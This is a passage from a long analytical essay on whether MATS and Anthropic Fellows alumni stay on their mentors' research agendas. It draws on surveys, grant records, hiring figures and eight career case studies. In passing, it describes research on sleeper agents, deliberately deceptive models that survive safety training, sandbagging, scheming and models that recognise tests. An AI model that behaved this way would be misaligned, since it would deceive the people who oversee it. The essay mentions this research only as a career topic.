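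Even if someone classified the papers by topic, many alumni would have too few to compare. In cohort 5, the median was one publication in both groups. It takes at least two to see whether someone returned to an agenda, and the second should be work they began after the program. The best group to start with would be the extension alumni of cohort 6, who had a median of three.

The extension may not have caused the gap. MATS gave extensions to fellows whose mentors endorsed them and whose plans or grant applications had done well, and those fellows might have published more anyway. Application data alone could predict publication moderately well. Given one fellow who published and one who didn't, MATS's statistical models ranked the right one higher roughly three times out of four, though MATS tested the models on the same small samples it had used to build them, so that figure is probably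 too high. A mentor who has worked with someone for ten weeks should be able to do better. In cohort 6, 57 of the 75 alumni published, and if mentors were good at spotting who would, their endorsements could have produced much of the gap between 62% and 94% even if the extra months had no effect.

The comparison group also changes over time. In the table, the share of alumni whose last cohort was an extension is 44% for cohort 6 and 78% for cohort 8. When most fellows continue, those who don't are an unusual group. Some may have had weak projects, while others may have gone straight into jobs that left them less time or permission to publish.

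### Counting people who are still in an extension

Longer extensions make early alumni surveys less informative. One year after the main program, fellows who took a four-month extension have been on their own for more than half the year, while those on a 12-month extension are still on it.

This problem is extreme in MATS's survey from the third quarter of 2025. Of the 106 respondents in its published table, 15 had the summer 2025 main program as their latest cohort, and 18 had the extension that followed it. The main program ended on August 22, so if those 33 replied before the end of September, they did so within six weeks of its end. Another 20 belonged to the previous extension, and some of them could still have been in it. Up to half of the respondents may therefore have had hardly any time to choose a new agenda.

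This would distort a survey that did record agendas. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of alumni in an extension are on their mentor's agenda, compared with 30% of those who have finished. If 10 of 100 alumni are in an extension, 36 of the 100 are on their mentor's agenda. If 40 are in an extension, 54 are. The rate rises by half, although people who finish are no more likely to stay than before. A program that lengthened its extensions or grew quickly would appear to be getting better at keeping people on their mentors' agendas.

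The simplest remedy is to count from the end of the extension instead of the main program, and to report fellows still in an extension separately.

### What independent grants allow, and what happens when they end

When outside funders paid for extensions, fellows could often continue afterward on another, similar grant. Zhang and colleagues list the purpose of each public grant that the Long-Term Future Fund made between May 2023 and the spring of 2024. Many of these grants extended a program project. Jonathan Ng, for example, received $32,650 to spend six months continuing a MATS project on detecting what language models know. Others funded the period after an extension. Chris Mathwin received $28,325 for six months of independent interpretability projects after the autumn 2023 extension, and Keith Wynroe received five months of funding to keep learning interpretability and continue open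 projects after MATS.

These grants kept people in the same area, and possibly on the same agenda, without a job at the mentor's organization. But a grant also lets a researcher change mentors or topics without changing employers. In August 2023, the fund paid Bilal Chughtai to work on an interpretability project supervised by Neel Nanda. Two months later, it gave Chughtai another grant for interpretability research, this time mentored by David Bau. Aidan Ewart had a part-time grant for independent interpretability research in October 2023. In March 2024, Ewart received funding for a MATS extension on latent adversarial training, which aims to make a model behave safely even when someone disturbs its internal activity.

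Funders have preferences about agendas too. During this period, the Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar for grants in mechanistic interpretability. Its managers thought other funders and employers were now supporting the area better, and they wanted to encourage work on other agendas. They called the change mild to moderate and continued to fund interpretability. But interpretability had featured in 37% of the fellows' talks at the end of the winter 2023–24 program, so a large part of that cohort would have found it somewhat harder to get a grant from the fund to continue the same work.

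Most of the grants lasted six months or less, so researchers who wanted to stay independent had to keep applying. The fund supported Logan Smith this way for two years, at $40,000 every six months. Smith's team published work on sparse autoencoders in that time, and Zhang believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported in that area. But the fund's standards depended on its finances and were strictest around September 2023. A researcher whose work was going well could still lose support at renewal because the fund was short of money.

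Most fellows who were considering independent research at the end of the spring 2024 extension worried about its stability, and some respondents wondered whether doing MATS again was their best realistic option. If a grant runs out and the only offer is from a team that works on something else, the fellow may have to change agendas.

Recent alumni seem to have relied less on outside money. In the 2025 survey, about 18 of the 20 respondents from cohorts 4 and 5 reported funding after MATS, compared with about 7 of the 33 from cohort 8, though MATS counted blank answers as no funding and the newest alumni had barely had time to apply. Still, now that MATS pays for the extension, many fellows won't need to find a grant until it ends, perhaps more than a year after they started the program. The funders may have changed by then. EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, has announced that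 it is closing the fund and starting a Transformative AI Fund, focused mainly on technical AI safety and AI governance.

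## How the first job after a program affects the agenda

When a fellow's funding runs out, their next topic depends partly on who will pay for it. Some continue alone on a grant. A third of the fellows MATS followed up after its spring 2024 extension were doing this. Most others who stay in research join the mentor's team, join another safety team, do a PhD or start an organization. Fellows are much more likely to stay on the mentor's agenda on some of these routes than on others, and even a job with the mentor's employer is weaker evidence than it seems that they stayed on it.

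### Joining the mentor's employer

The Anthropic Fellows Program has the best figures on this route because Anthropic runs the program and employs most of its mentors. In its call for the January 2027 cohort, Anthropic reported that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined the company to work full time on AI safety. If nearly all of the 200-odd fellows since early 2025 have finished, that is at least 70 people.

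Anthropic gave a higher figure earlier, when it was recruiting for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026. It said that over 40% of previous fellows had received a full-time offer. That figure probably rests on few people, since Anthropic had planned a first cohort of only 10 to 15, and 40% of 15 is six. It also measures offers, while the 35% measures fellows who joined. If 40% of fellows receive an offer and one in eight of those turns it down, 35% join, so the drop doesn't show that Anthropic became less willing to hire fellows. In June 2026, Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gave a range of 25 to 50% for offers, which suggests that the rate varied a good deal between cohorts.

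MATS gives no equivalent figure, but it says that people in its Anthropic stream, which also has mentors from other organizations, often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI.

In a September 2025 job advertisement, Anthropic wrote that most of the recent hires to its Alignment Science team had come from the Fellows Program and similar programs. The "similar programs" probably include MATS. This is some evidence of which team the Anthropic fellows joined, but it doesn't show what share of them joined Alignment Science. If the team hired ten people and six had been fellows, any number of other fellows could have joined the interpretability or security teams.

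Knowing which team a former fellow joined isn't enough to identify their research agenda. Samuel Marks leads the Cognitive Oversight subteam of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. According to MATS, the subteam aims to oversee models by checking their internal processing for anything suspicious, instead of relying on their behavior. Another Anthropic mentor has led work on sleeper agents (models that behave well until something triggers hidden bad behavior), on using language models to attack other language models, and on getting models to debate each other. A former fellow could stay with that mentor for years and change agendas several times.

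Alex Cloud's fellowship project, which Marks co-mentored, was on subliminal learning, in which one model passes traits to another through data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud now works on the Alignment Science team, and MATS gives gradient routing, a way to confine what a model learns to chosen parts of the model, as an example of Cloud's interests. In a hiring statistic, Cloud would count as a fellow who stayed, although the topic seems to have changed.

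The work also changes after the fellowship. Fellows mainly use open-source models and public interfaces, and aim to produce a paper in four months. In its standard text for full-time job advertisements, Anthropic says it works "as a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts" rather than on smaller puzzles. This probably exaggerates how unified the research is, but employees still have to fit in with the company's priorities. A fellowship project is closer to one of the smaller puzzles, so a manager might well move a new employee to whatever a larger project needs. A fellow who joins the mentor's own team is most likely to find the old project among the company's priorities.

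Future hiring figures could be harder to interpret unless Anthropic reports each track separately. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* lists tracks for the January 2027 round in reinforcement learning and in machine learning systems and performance, as well as in AI safety and security. Someone hired from the reinforcement learning track may never have had a safety agenda to stay on.

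### Moving to another safety team

MATS once interviewed senior people at 31 AI safety teams about the kinds of researchers they needed. Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, went over the results around the start of 2026 in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. MATS had sorted the answers into three types of researcher:

- Connectors turn theoretical arguments about AI safety into new lines of experimental work.
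- Iterators develop existing lines of work through experiments, and need good judgment about which experiments to run.
- Amplifiers manage people and projects so that a team can grow.

Kidd said that iterators made up most of the field and most of the demand, while teams of about 10 to 30 people wanted amplifiers most. Hardly anyone was hiring connectors. People who are good at starting new agendas tend to be well known already and often run their own organizations.

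A team that hires an iterator usually wants help with its own agenda. A fellow who spent the program on AI control can continue that work on a control team, but will be expected to work on evaluations at a team that builds them. High demand for iterators therefore favors people willing to adopt an employer's agenda, whether or not it resembles their mentor's. Amplifiers have even less reason to bring a research topic with them, and Kidd expected them to become the most sought-after type within a year or two, as AI took over more of the technical work.

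What gets people hired also transfers fairly well between agendas. Kidd named a visible piece of research, enough technical ability, and references from people the employer trusts. Jason Koeller, for example, developed probes to detect sandbagging (a model's deliberate underperformance) as an Anthropic fellow and then moved to the nonprofit FAR.AI, according to its profile *Jason Koeller*.

A mentor's reference may help most when a fellow applies to work with the mentor's collaborators, which would keep the fellow close to the mentor's agenda. But a mentor who vouches for the fellow's general research ability can also help them get a job on a different agenda.

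Some of what fellows learn is specific to one agenda. At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, MATS found that lack of experience with a specific alignment agenda was among the career obstacles that had shrunk the most. That experience should be most useful on a team with the same agenda. If employers give it much weight, fellows will tend to get offers for work close to their mentor's, even when they apply widely.

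New employees on growing teams may eventually get more say over the research. Kidd said that fast-growing organizations wanted recruits who could soon lead projects or manage others, and had heard of one person on Anthropic's Alignment Science team who managed 18 people. Someone who joins to work on a team's agenda might therefore be choosing the team's projects a year or two later, and the original agenda could be a poor guide to what they choose.

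### Starting or resuming a PhD

Almost half of the fellows in the winter 2023–24 program were students, and 28% either had a PhD or were studying for one. For many people, then, the "first job" after the program is a degree they had already started. A PhD student who returns to their university and resumes work on their supervisor's topic has left the mentor's agenda, but they may only ever have meant to take a break from their thesis.

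People who begin a PhD after the program have more choice, since they can use their program project to find a supervisor with similar interests. But supervisors usually have agendas too, and a student with their own scholarship has more room to disagree than one paid from the supervisor's grant.

Some agendas are also difficult to pursue at a university. Neel Nanda has pointed out that some alignment research requires direct access to the most advanced models, which outsiders may not have. Most fellowship projects are probably easier to continue elsewhere. Anthropic's fellows mainly work with models anyone can use, although their computing budget of about $15,000 a month would come to $60,000 over the program, more than many students could expect. MATS budgets $12,000 per fellow for computing, and Kidd said that most people spend far less. For most MATS fellows, the supervisor's interests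 are therefore likely to be a bigger constraint than the cost of experiments.

### Starting an organization

According to MATS, about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, or roughly 45 of the 446 it counted at the time. Founders have more freedom to choose their agenda than alumni on any other route. Starting an organization also makes sense for connectors, since few existing teams want to hire someone to invent a new agenda.

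MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* describes how Jesse Hoogland worked in a stream on deceptive AI, became interested during that time in how models develop as they train, and now runs Timaeus, which studies that topic. Hoogland's new agenda grew out of the program but wasn't the mentor's. Other founders may join someone else's idea as co-founders, or use a company to continue their mentor's work on a larger scale. The 10% figure doesn't separate these cases, and it includes people who founded something after one or more other jobs.

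Founders still need money, and in 2024 Kidd knew of many alumni who were struggling to fund new organizations. A researcher in AI policy suggested that $300,000 would cover a team of three for about nine months, which Kidd thought reasonable but a little low. By the start of 2026, Kidd was describing funding as much easier to get, with large amounts available from Coefficient Giving, about a dozen venture capital firms focused on AI safety, and several incubators.

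More money helps some agendas more than others. Venture capital suits founders who can turn their research into a product customers will buy, such as a tool for testing models. Founders who want to work on the mathematics of agents will probably need philanthropic funding. Philanthropic funders can influence founders' choice of topic without dictating it, because founders can see which proposals get funded.

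In 2024, Nanda was skeptical of inexperienced researchers starting organizations and thought it was much easier with more experience. Fellows who take that advice will spend their first years working on an employer's agenda, even if they have their own. A follow-up two years after the program would cover only their time with an employer and miss any organizations they start later.

### Whether jobs matter more than conviction

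On each of these routes, an employer, supervisor or funder has some influence over the topic. But the winter 2023–24 cohort provides the best evidence that fellows don't simply work on whatever someone will pay for.

Before a career fair that winter, 23 fellows told MATS which organizations they wanted to meet. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI ranked highest. In the comments on MATS's retrospective on the program, the AI policy researcher asked why fellows were so much more interested in these companies than in government institutes and evaluation groups. Kidd replied that most of the cohort worked on agendas whose leading teams were at the companies. By Kidd's count, interpretability made up 44% of the fellows' research, and oversight and control another 17%. He added that fellows seemed to like the idea of working at a government AI safety institute or an evaluations organization,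 but "would prefer to continue pursuing their current research agenda".

Kidd called this anecdotal, and it concerns what fellows wanted before most of them had to choose between offers. Kidd also suspected that selection could explain the preference, since the fellows had competed hard to get into MATS to work on those agendas. The policy researcher went further, arguing that the cohort's interests were "a function of the program and its selection process" and that MATS would have seen different preferences if it had chosen more mentors and fellows interested in governance.

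This seems right about where the preference came from, but the preference may still affect which job an alum takes. Someone who wanted to do interpretability before the program, and still wants to afterward, may turn down a job in evaluations for that reason. Their staying on the agenda is then poor evidence that the mentor persuaded them of anything.

The policy researcher also suspected that the causation ran both ways, and that some people choose topics the big companies work on because they hope to be hired there. Such a fellow would say they wanted to continue with interpretability, but might quickly drop it if Anthropic offered them a job on something else.

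Nanda, who had ten fellows that winter, added that it was "often but not always true" that fellows wanted to keep working in the same field as their MATS project. This is one mentor's impression. It also refers to the wider field, so presumably fewer fellows want to stay on the same agenda.

Mentors also rated how committed their fellows were to reducing the risks from AI. The median was 8 out of 10, where 5 described someone who might switch focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient. These ratings suggest that most fellows were strongly committed to the field as a whole, but a person who cares mainly about reducing risk has good reason to abandon an agenda that stops looking useful. A fellow with a high rating might therefore either stay on the mentor's agenda or switch.

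There were few jobs for the fellows, whatever they preferred. In April 2024, Olah, Carter and colleagues (2024) estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability. Seventeen of them were on Anthropic's interpretability team, which had hired ten people during 2023 and expected to keep growing. If 44% of the 63 fellows in the winter program worked on interpretability, that is about 28 people, nearly three times as many as Anthropic's team hired in 2023. They also competed with previous MATS cohorts and everyone else in the field. Fellows in AI control had a similar problem, since Nanda believed that Redwood Research, which did good work in that area, wasn't hiring.

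Most of these fellows could not have gone straight into a salaried job on their agenda, however strongly they believed in it. They could look for a grant or a PhD place, or change direction. That fits the spring 2024 extension, where most fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab but none had clearly done so five months later. Some may have needed longer. Sara Price, who was in that extension, is listed as a potential mentor in Anthropic's call for its May and July 2026 cohorts.

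An employer can also change agendas after hiring someone. Several MATS alumni had worked on empirical agent foundations, which studies what goals and planning look like in real systems. Kidd would have been glad to see that work continue at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but the institute had turned toward technical governance, and one of those alumni, Peter Barnett, now worked on governance there. Barnett may have changed direction because of the job, but it is equally possible that he and the institute had come to the same view of what was most useful.

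By 2026, there were many more jobs. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling in size each year and FAR.AI was doubling. The Shallow Review estimated in late 2025 that pragmatic interpretability had 30 to 60 full-time workers, about as many as Olah and colleagues had estimated for all of mechanistic interpretability a year and a half earlier. But Kidd put the AI safety field's overall growth at only about 25% a year, while applications to MATS were growing by 40 to 70%. Hiring managers told MATS that they had money and clear needs but could find few people who met their standards. The strongest fellows can therefore probably choose between offers now, while others may still have to take the only one they get.

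Even when alumni can choose between jobs, some research agendas have more new openings than others. If one company's team triples while the field grows by a quarter, a larger share of the available jobs will be on that company's agendas. Alumni as a group could drift toward those agendas even if none of them changed their mind about which research is best.

Pay could have the same effect. Kidd's rough guess was that a junior software engineer at a frontier company earned about $350,000, while research scientists at FAR.AI earned between $100,000 and $170,000, though the FAR.AI salaries might have risen. A fellow who can continue their agenda only at a nonprofit may have to give up half their potential salary to do so. Some fellows would accept that. When MATS asked alumni of its earlier programs what stipend they would have accepted, 35% said they would have taken part for nothing. But a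 few months without pay is a smaller sacrifice than years on a lower salary, and the survey couldn't include people who had stayed away because of the money.

In 2024, the available jobs probably determined what many interpretability fellows worked on after their program, because there were so few places to continue. The argument is weaker for strong candidates in 2026. To test it, a program would need to record the offers each fellow received as well as the one they accepted. It could then look at fellows who had to choose between a job on their mentor's agenda and a better-paid job on something else, since fellows with only one offer reveal little about their convictions.

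## Alumni who stayed, switched or started something new

Public profiles, paper lists and forum posts show what a few alumni worked on with their mentor, what they moved on to and, occasionally, why.

Neel Nanda's former fellows are the nearest thing to a tracked group. In a 2025 podcast interview for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin said that Nanda had mentored about 50 people in four years. Wiblin thought seven of them were doing important work at frontier AI companies and several had important jobs in government or regulation. MATS's *Neel Nanda*, which describes the stream for winter 2027, gives a total of about 60 people. The figure of seven comes from an interviewer's introduction and counts only one kind of success.

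### One project, three careers

In 2023, Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing worked together on a MATS project. Nanda and Tom McGrath mentored it, according to the project's blog post, *All's Fair in Love and Love* (2023). Rushing thanked both mentors in his own post, *Copy Suppression and SERI MATS 2023*.

The three fellows studied one attention head, a component that passes information between words, in the language model GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", the model would tend to predict "love" again, but the head suppresses the repeated word and the model predicts "war" instead. The fellows disabled everything else the head did and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. By their measure, this copy suppression explained 76.9% of what the head did. This was ambitious reverse-engineering, since they tried to account for everything one component does on any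 text.

McDougall, who founded the ARENA training program, spent about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team and now works on the interpretability team that Nanda leads at Google DeepMind. Engels, a colleague there, lists McDougall as a primary contributor to a 2026 paper on which Nanda advised. So McDougall is still in interpretability and works with the same mentor again, but the team has given up the kind of reverse-engineering the 2023 project attempted.

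Conmy had already worked on interpretability at Redwood Research before MATS, so the interest in the area predated the mentorship. Conmy joined Nanda's team in 2023 and spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Later work was more practical. MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, a profile from that period, names Conmy as one of the core engineers who first added probes to deployed Gemini models. By June 2026, Conmy's website described the job as post-training Gemini (shaping the model's behavior after its initial training) and mentioned interpretability only as earlier work. Conmy has apparently moved again since then, because MATS lists Conmy as an Anthropic employee for a newer stream that tests interpretability techniques on safety problems. Conmy also plans to interview people from Nanda's selection process whom Nanda can't take on.

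A follow-up in 2024 would have shown Conmy working on interpretability, the mentor's area, and on the mentor's team. One in June 2026 would have shown Conmy at the same employer but working in a different area, and one a few months later would have shown Conmy at a different employer and working on interpretability again.

Rushing was an undergraduate at the time, and copy suppression was his first paper. He later worked on AI control with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, and is now on Redwood's technical staff. Relative to the 2023 project, he has left both his mentors and their research area. But MATS lists his stream as Redwood Research, which could refer to a later period as a fellow or a current role as a mentor. If he was a fellow there, he is also one of the clearest examples of someone who stayed, because he joined the organization that had supervised his work and continued on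 the same subject. A database that allowed only one stream per person would show him as having either switched or stayed, depending on which stream it kept.

The records are also incomplete. The MATS page for the paper by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues lists McDougall and Rushing as the fellows but omits Conmy, whose own website lists MATS in 2023. A list of Nanda's former fellows compiled from MATS's paper pages could therefore miss Conmy, the only one of the three who went straight to Nanda's team.

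### When the mentor's agenda moves

In another interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described moving from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". One early inspiration was his study of a small model trained on modular addition, the kind of sum people do on a clock face. He found from its weights that it had learned an elegant algorithm based on Fourier transforms, and he hoped researchers could understand everything important in much larger models the same way. Nanda still thinks this was worth trying. But he no longer expects anyone to understand a model well enough to guarantee that it isn't deceptive, and he thinks no other method will provide that guarantee either.

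MATS dates Nanda's growing pessimism to mid-2024. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the team had spent the first half of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activity more accurately. He didn't think this had taught him much about whether the technique was useful. The team then tried it on concrete tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. Nanda now wants researchers to test even exploratory work objectively after about two weeks.

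The stream therefore had at least three lines of work in about three years. In 2023, fellows explained parts of a small model. In 2024, many worked on sparse autoencoders, which still served the goal of complete understanding. Since then, fellows have worked on problems such as how to interpret a model's written reasoning. Working on that problem now would be a change of agenda for a 2023 fellow but not for a 2025 fellow. To calculate what share of Nanda's fellows stayed on his agenda, a researcher would have to compare each fellow's later work with the agenda at the time of their project, not with Nanda's current description of it.

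Nanda mentored Joseph Bloom in the winter 2023–24 cohort, after Bloom had done independent interpretability research. All eight posts on Bloom's forum profile from the end of March to December 2024 are about sparse autoencoders. He also supervised a project on them for LASR Labs during this period, and he co-founded Decode Research, which builds tools for AI safety researchers. So Bloom stayed on Nanda's agenda for nine months after the program without working for Nanda's employer.

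Bloom next joined the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. An earlier version of his profile describes his team there as primarily focused on mechanistic interpretability. The current version lists the team's concerns as oversight, auditing and scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. His posts since mid-2025 have mostly been about sandbagging and models that can detect when someone is testing them. Two years after the program, he was still in research and at least partly in interpretability, but had left the sparse autoencoder agenda.

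In April 2026, Bloom's profile listed a post about steering a large open-weight model's internal activity to stop it from recognizing tests. Nanda had opened his December talk with Anthropic's use of the same method, in which researchers took the difference between a model's activity on test-like prompts and on ordinary ones, and subtracted it. Bloom had therefore ended up close to Nanda's new agenda at a different organization. Nanda may have influenced him, but Bloom's team was already publishing on sandbagging in July 2025, several months before Nanda announced his new agenda. A government institute has its own reasons to want methods that work on current models, and both researchers had seen the disappointing results with sparse autoencoders.

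It may be misleading to say that Conmy and McDougall followed their mentor, because former fellows may have influenced Nanda's thinking as much as he influenced theirs. According to the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Conmy and McDougall co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the post that announced the change. Bilal Chughtai, whose grant-funded project Nanda had supervised in 2023, was also a co-author. When the post came out, Conmy had worked alongside Nanda for about two years.

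None of these four former fellows clearly continued with complete reverse-engineering after Nanda gave it up. The closest candidate is Robert Krzyzanowski, who wrote several papers on sparse autoencoders with Nanda and Conmy in 2024. MATS describes his focus as mechanistic interpretability and the transparency of training, but doesn't name his mentor or date the description. Among about 60 people, some probably kept to the original agenda, but they are harder to find than those who joined Nanda's team.

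Fellows from the summer 2025 cohort might be the most useful to follow. Nanda told later applicants that five of the eight had arrived with minimal experience in mechanistic interpretability. If those five still work on it in 2027, an earlier research record in the field won't explain why, though it might for Conmy or Bloom.

### Evan Hubinger's former fellows

Evan Hubinger's work changed at least as much as Nanda's. In summer 2022, Hubinger was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and mentored Johannes Treutlein on a theoretical project. The project led to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a paper about how people might safely get useful work from AI systems that only make predictions. Treutlein published a follow-up in 2023 on how to reward honest predictions, and started a PhD at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley (MATS, *Johannes Treutlein*).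 Since 2024, he has worked on alignment stress-testing at Anthropic.

Hubinger leads the stress-testing team, according to The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*. In the experiments discussed there, researchers deliberately trained models to be deceptive and found that the deception survived safety training. In 2023, Treutlein was on the original agenda but at a different institution from Hubinger. By 2025 he was working with Hubinger again, on a different agenda. A study that tracked only his agenda, or only whether he worked with Hubinger, would have reached opposite conclusions in those two years.

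Jesse Hoogland, who now runs Timaeus, was in Hubinger's stream the following winter and stayed for the extension. MATS's *Jesse Hoogland* recounts that two conferences he helped organize turned his interest in how models train into a new agenda, developmental interpretability. Timaeus began as a plan in June 2023 and named Hubinger as one of its two advisers when it launched, so Hoogland evidently left his mentor's agenda without falling out with him. In 2026, Timaeus was still applying singular learning theory to interpretability and alignment, and Hoogland has now spent more than three years on an agenda that didn't exist when the program began.

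Marius Hobbhahn was in the same cohort, also under Hubinger. He was already in the field. The grant record *Marius Hobbhahn* shows he received $30,103 in July 2022 for nine months of independent AI safety research alongside his PhD. During that period, he also worked part time at Epoch, which studies trends in AI. MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn* mentions several posts on mechanistic interpretability from his time in the program. Hobbhahn says he started his present job as co-founder and CEO of Apollo Research in May 2023.

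Apollo began with both evaluations and interpretability. It now focuses on scheming, evaluations and control, according to MATS, and Hobbhahn leads the evaluations team. This is a change of area from his posts during the program, but scheming is close to deceptive AI, the subject of Hubinger's stream. Hobbhahn may have moved toward his mentor's concerns after he left the program, or he may have shared them before he arrived.

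Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without the program, because founders need to know and trust each other, and the program had let participants see each other's work without committing to anything. The cohort of 58 fellows also ran its own study groups, including one on mechanistic interpretability, according to MATS's *Winter 2023*. People in a stream on deceptive AI could therefore have picked up an interest in interpretability from someone other than their mentor.

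### Leaving theory, and leaving research

Before MATS, Thomas Larsen was teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason under deep uncertainty. He told MATS that he had chosen it because he liked math and that he had no view at the time about which parts of alignment mattered. He was a fellow with John Wentworth in summer 2022 and with Nate Soares the following winter, and continued his winter project at MIRI. Larsen then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization. He is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, and a guest fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund.

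Larsen left his mentors' agendas, then left research, and later returned to a different kind of research. If a follow-up had taken place while he was at the Center for AI Policy, he would have counted as having left research for good. He has not publicly explained each move in detail, but a colleague has described why the work at MIRI was difficult to continue.

In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a dialogue with Bird Concept and Raemon, Kwa recalled that Larsen joined the team from MATS around January 2023. The team wanted basic insights into idealized forms of goal-directed thinking. Its members would pick a problem, find it was intractable or not quite what they wanted, and drop it after a few days or months. They spent about one week in six talking to Soares, for around four hours a day. Kwa thought a short weekly meeting would have worked better, though Soares had said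 it would be a greater burden on him.

Kwa asked Soares which research outside the main direction he would approve of, then worked on two of the resulting ideas on and off for a few months. When Kwa came back for advice, Soares said he had never been very excited about either. By March, Kwa had concluded that the project didn't generate enough concrete problems, and went part time. Kwa later said that criticism from Buck Shlegeris would have been reason enough to leave sooner if it had come earlier.

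Kwa gave up on theory because the research wasn't working, and interpretability and control seemed to have clearer problems and many good recent results. Neither a loss of funding nor a better job offer prompted the change. According to METR's *Thomas Kwa*, Kwa did interpretability research through MATS after leaving MIRI, then joined METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Kwa was at OpenAI by September 2026. Several of Kwa's posts that year were about how much AI speeds up research, so the switch to interpretability doesn't seem to have been permanent either.

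Peter Barnett was on the same team and later moved to governance work, as did MIRI. Kwa's account suggests that the original research was also making little progress, which gave people less reason to stay on it.

Kay Kozaronek has moved further from research than Larsen. He now works on AI Safety Connect, which brings diplomats together with people in AI safety. MATS's *Kay Kozaronek* lists him in the winter 2022–23 cohort but doesn't name a mentor. Whoever his mentor was, he meets only the loosest definition of staying because he has left research.

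Alumni in governance can also stay close to their program work. Naci Cankaya studied AI hardware and its supply chains at MATS under Mauricio Baker, and now works at MIRI on ways to verify what AI developers are doing. The two subjects are closely related, because governments would probably need to track chips to enforce an international agreement on AI. Cankaya is still in the same area and perhaps on the same agenda, but MATS doesn't say when he did the project, so he may not have had long to change direction.

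### How the careers compare

The table applies the five meanings of staying to the eight alumni with a confirmed mentor and cohort year. It compares each person's program work with their latest known position. For Rushing, program work means the 2023 project, and for Larsen it means his work with both mentors.

| Alum | Program work | In AI safety | In research | Same area | Same agenda | With the mentor |
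|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conmy | Copy suppression, Nanda and McGrath | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No longer |
| McDougall | Copy suppression, Nanda and McGrath | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, Nanda |
| Rushing | Copy suppression, Nanda and McGrath | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bloom | Probably sparse autoencoders, Nanda | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Treutlein | Predictive models, Hubinger | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
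| Hoogland | Deceptive AI, Hubinger | Yes | Yes | No | No | As an adviser |
| Hobbhahn | Interpretability posts, Hubinger | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Larsen | Theory, Wentworth and Soares | Yes | Yes, after a break | No | No | No |

All eight work in AI safety, but none is still on the agenda they worked on in their program. Some of these classifications are debatable. One could generously say that Hobbhahn is working on Hubinger's original problem, or that Nanda's pragmatic approach is a new stage of the same agenda. Only McDougall and Treutlein still work directly with their mentor, and they would count as having stayed only if the agenda were defined as whatever the mentor does now.

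Time since the program matters too. These eight finished between 2022 and 2024, and two or more years is a long time for a line of AI research. Bloom, Conmy and Treutlein all continued with something close to their program work for a while. Many alumni may do this for about a year and then move on, much as their mentors do.

### Why these careers don't give a rate

These eight alumni include people who joined their mentor's team, left it, returned after a PhD, switched areas or started organizations. Well-known alumni are not typical, so these careers can't show how common each path is. Five of the eight (McDougall, Bloom, Hoogland, Hobbhahn and Larsen) have founded or co-founded an organization or training program, while the share among all MATS alumni is closer to 10%. Founders can choose their own agenda, so having this many in the group could make switching look more common than it is.

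Other biases make staying look more common. A mentor's website or team page features former fellows who stayed. People who leave AI safety are harder to trace, and programs have less reason to advertise them. None of the eight left the field, although roughly a quarter of MATS alumni no longer work in it. Fame could also distort the figures in either direction if researchers become well known by sticking with one problem or by switching to a better one at the right time.

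Nanda's figures have the same problem. Even if all seven people at frontier companies were working on his agenda, the rate among about 50 former fellows could be anything from 14% to 100%, depending on what the other 43 or so work on. More success stories would narrow the range only slightly.

Public profiles are also unreliable about dates and mentors. MATS's *Sara Price* lists Anthropic as Price's employer, but the text below calls Price an independent researcher. A newer page, MATS's *Anthropic*, describes Price as leading the company's work on alignment training. Price's MATS project was on hidden behaviors that a model shows only when it encounters events from after its training. Price, Panickssery and colleagues found that language models could tell past events from future ones. The paper's last two authors were Sam Bowman and Asa Cooper Stickland, and either could have been the mentor.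 Price's move from hidden behaviors to adversarial robustness and then to alignment training is fairly well documented, but it is impossible to say whether Price stayed on the mentor's agenda without knowing who the mentor was.

A list of every fellow Nanda has mentored, with the topic and date of each project, would solve most of these problems for one stream. Sixty people is few enough to look up individually. Those who no longer publish would be the hardest to classify, but leaving them out would make the retention rate too high.

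## How often trainees in other sciences leave their mentor's topic

Academic careers are much easier to trace than those of fellowship alumni, because online genealogies record who trained whom, nearly all academics publish papers, and many of the careers are already complete. Researchers have used these records to compare the topics of many thousands of trainees with those of their mentors. They mostly wanted to know whether staying close to a mentor's topic helps a career, so the main studies don't report what share of trainees were still on that topic after a given number of years. Their results do suggest that successful scientists usually move partly and gradually away from their mentor's topics.

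### Close at first, further away later

Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 life scientists, most of them in neuroscience. Each had one mentor for a doctorate and another for a postdoc, the temporary research job that often follows. They measured similarity by comparing the words in the trainee's abstracts with the words in each mentor's, giving more weight to distinctive words. They used only papers from before the end of the postdoc and excluded papers the trainee and mentor wrote together, because these would have made every pair look alike.

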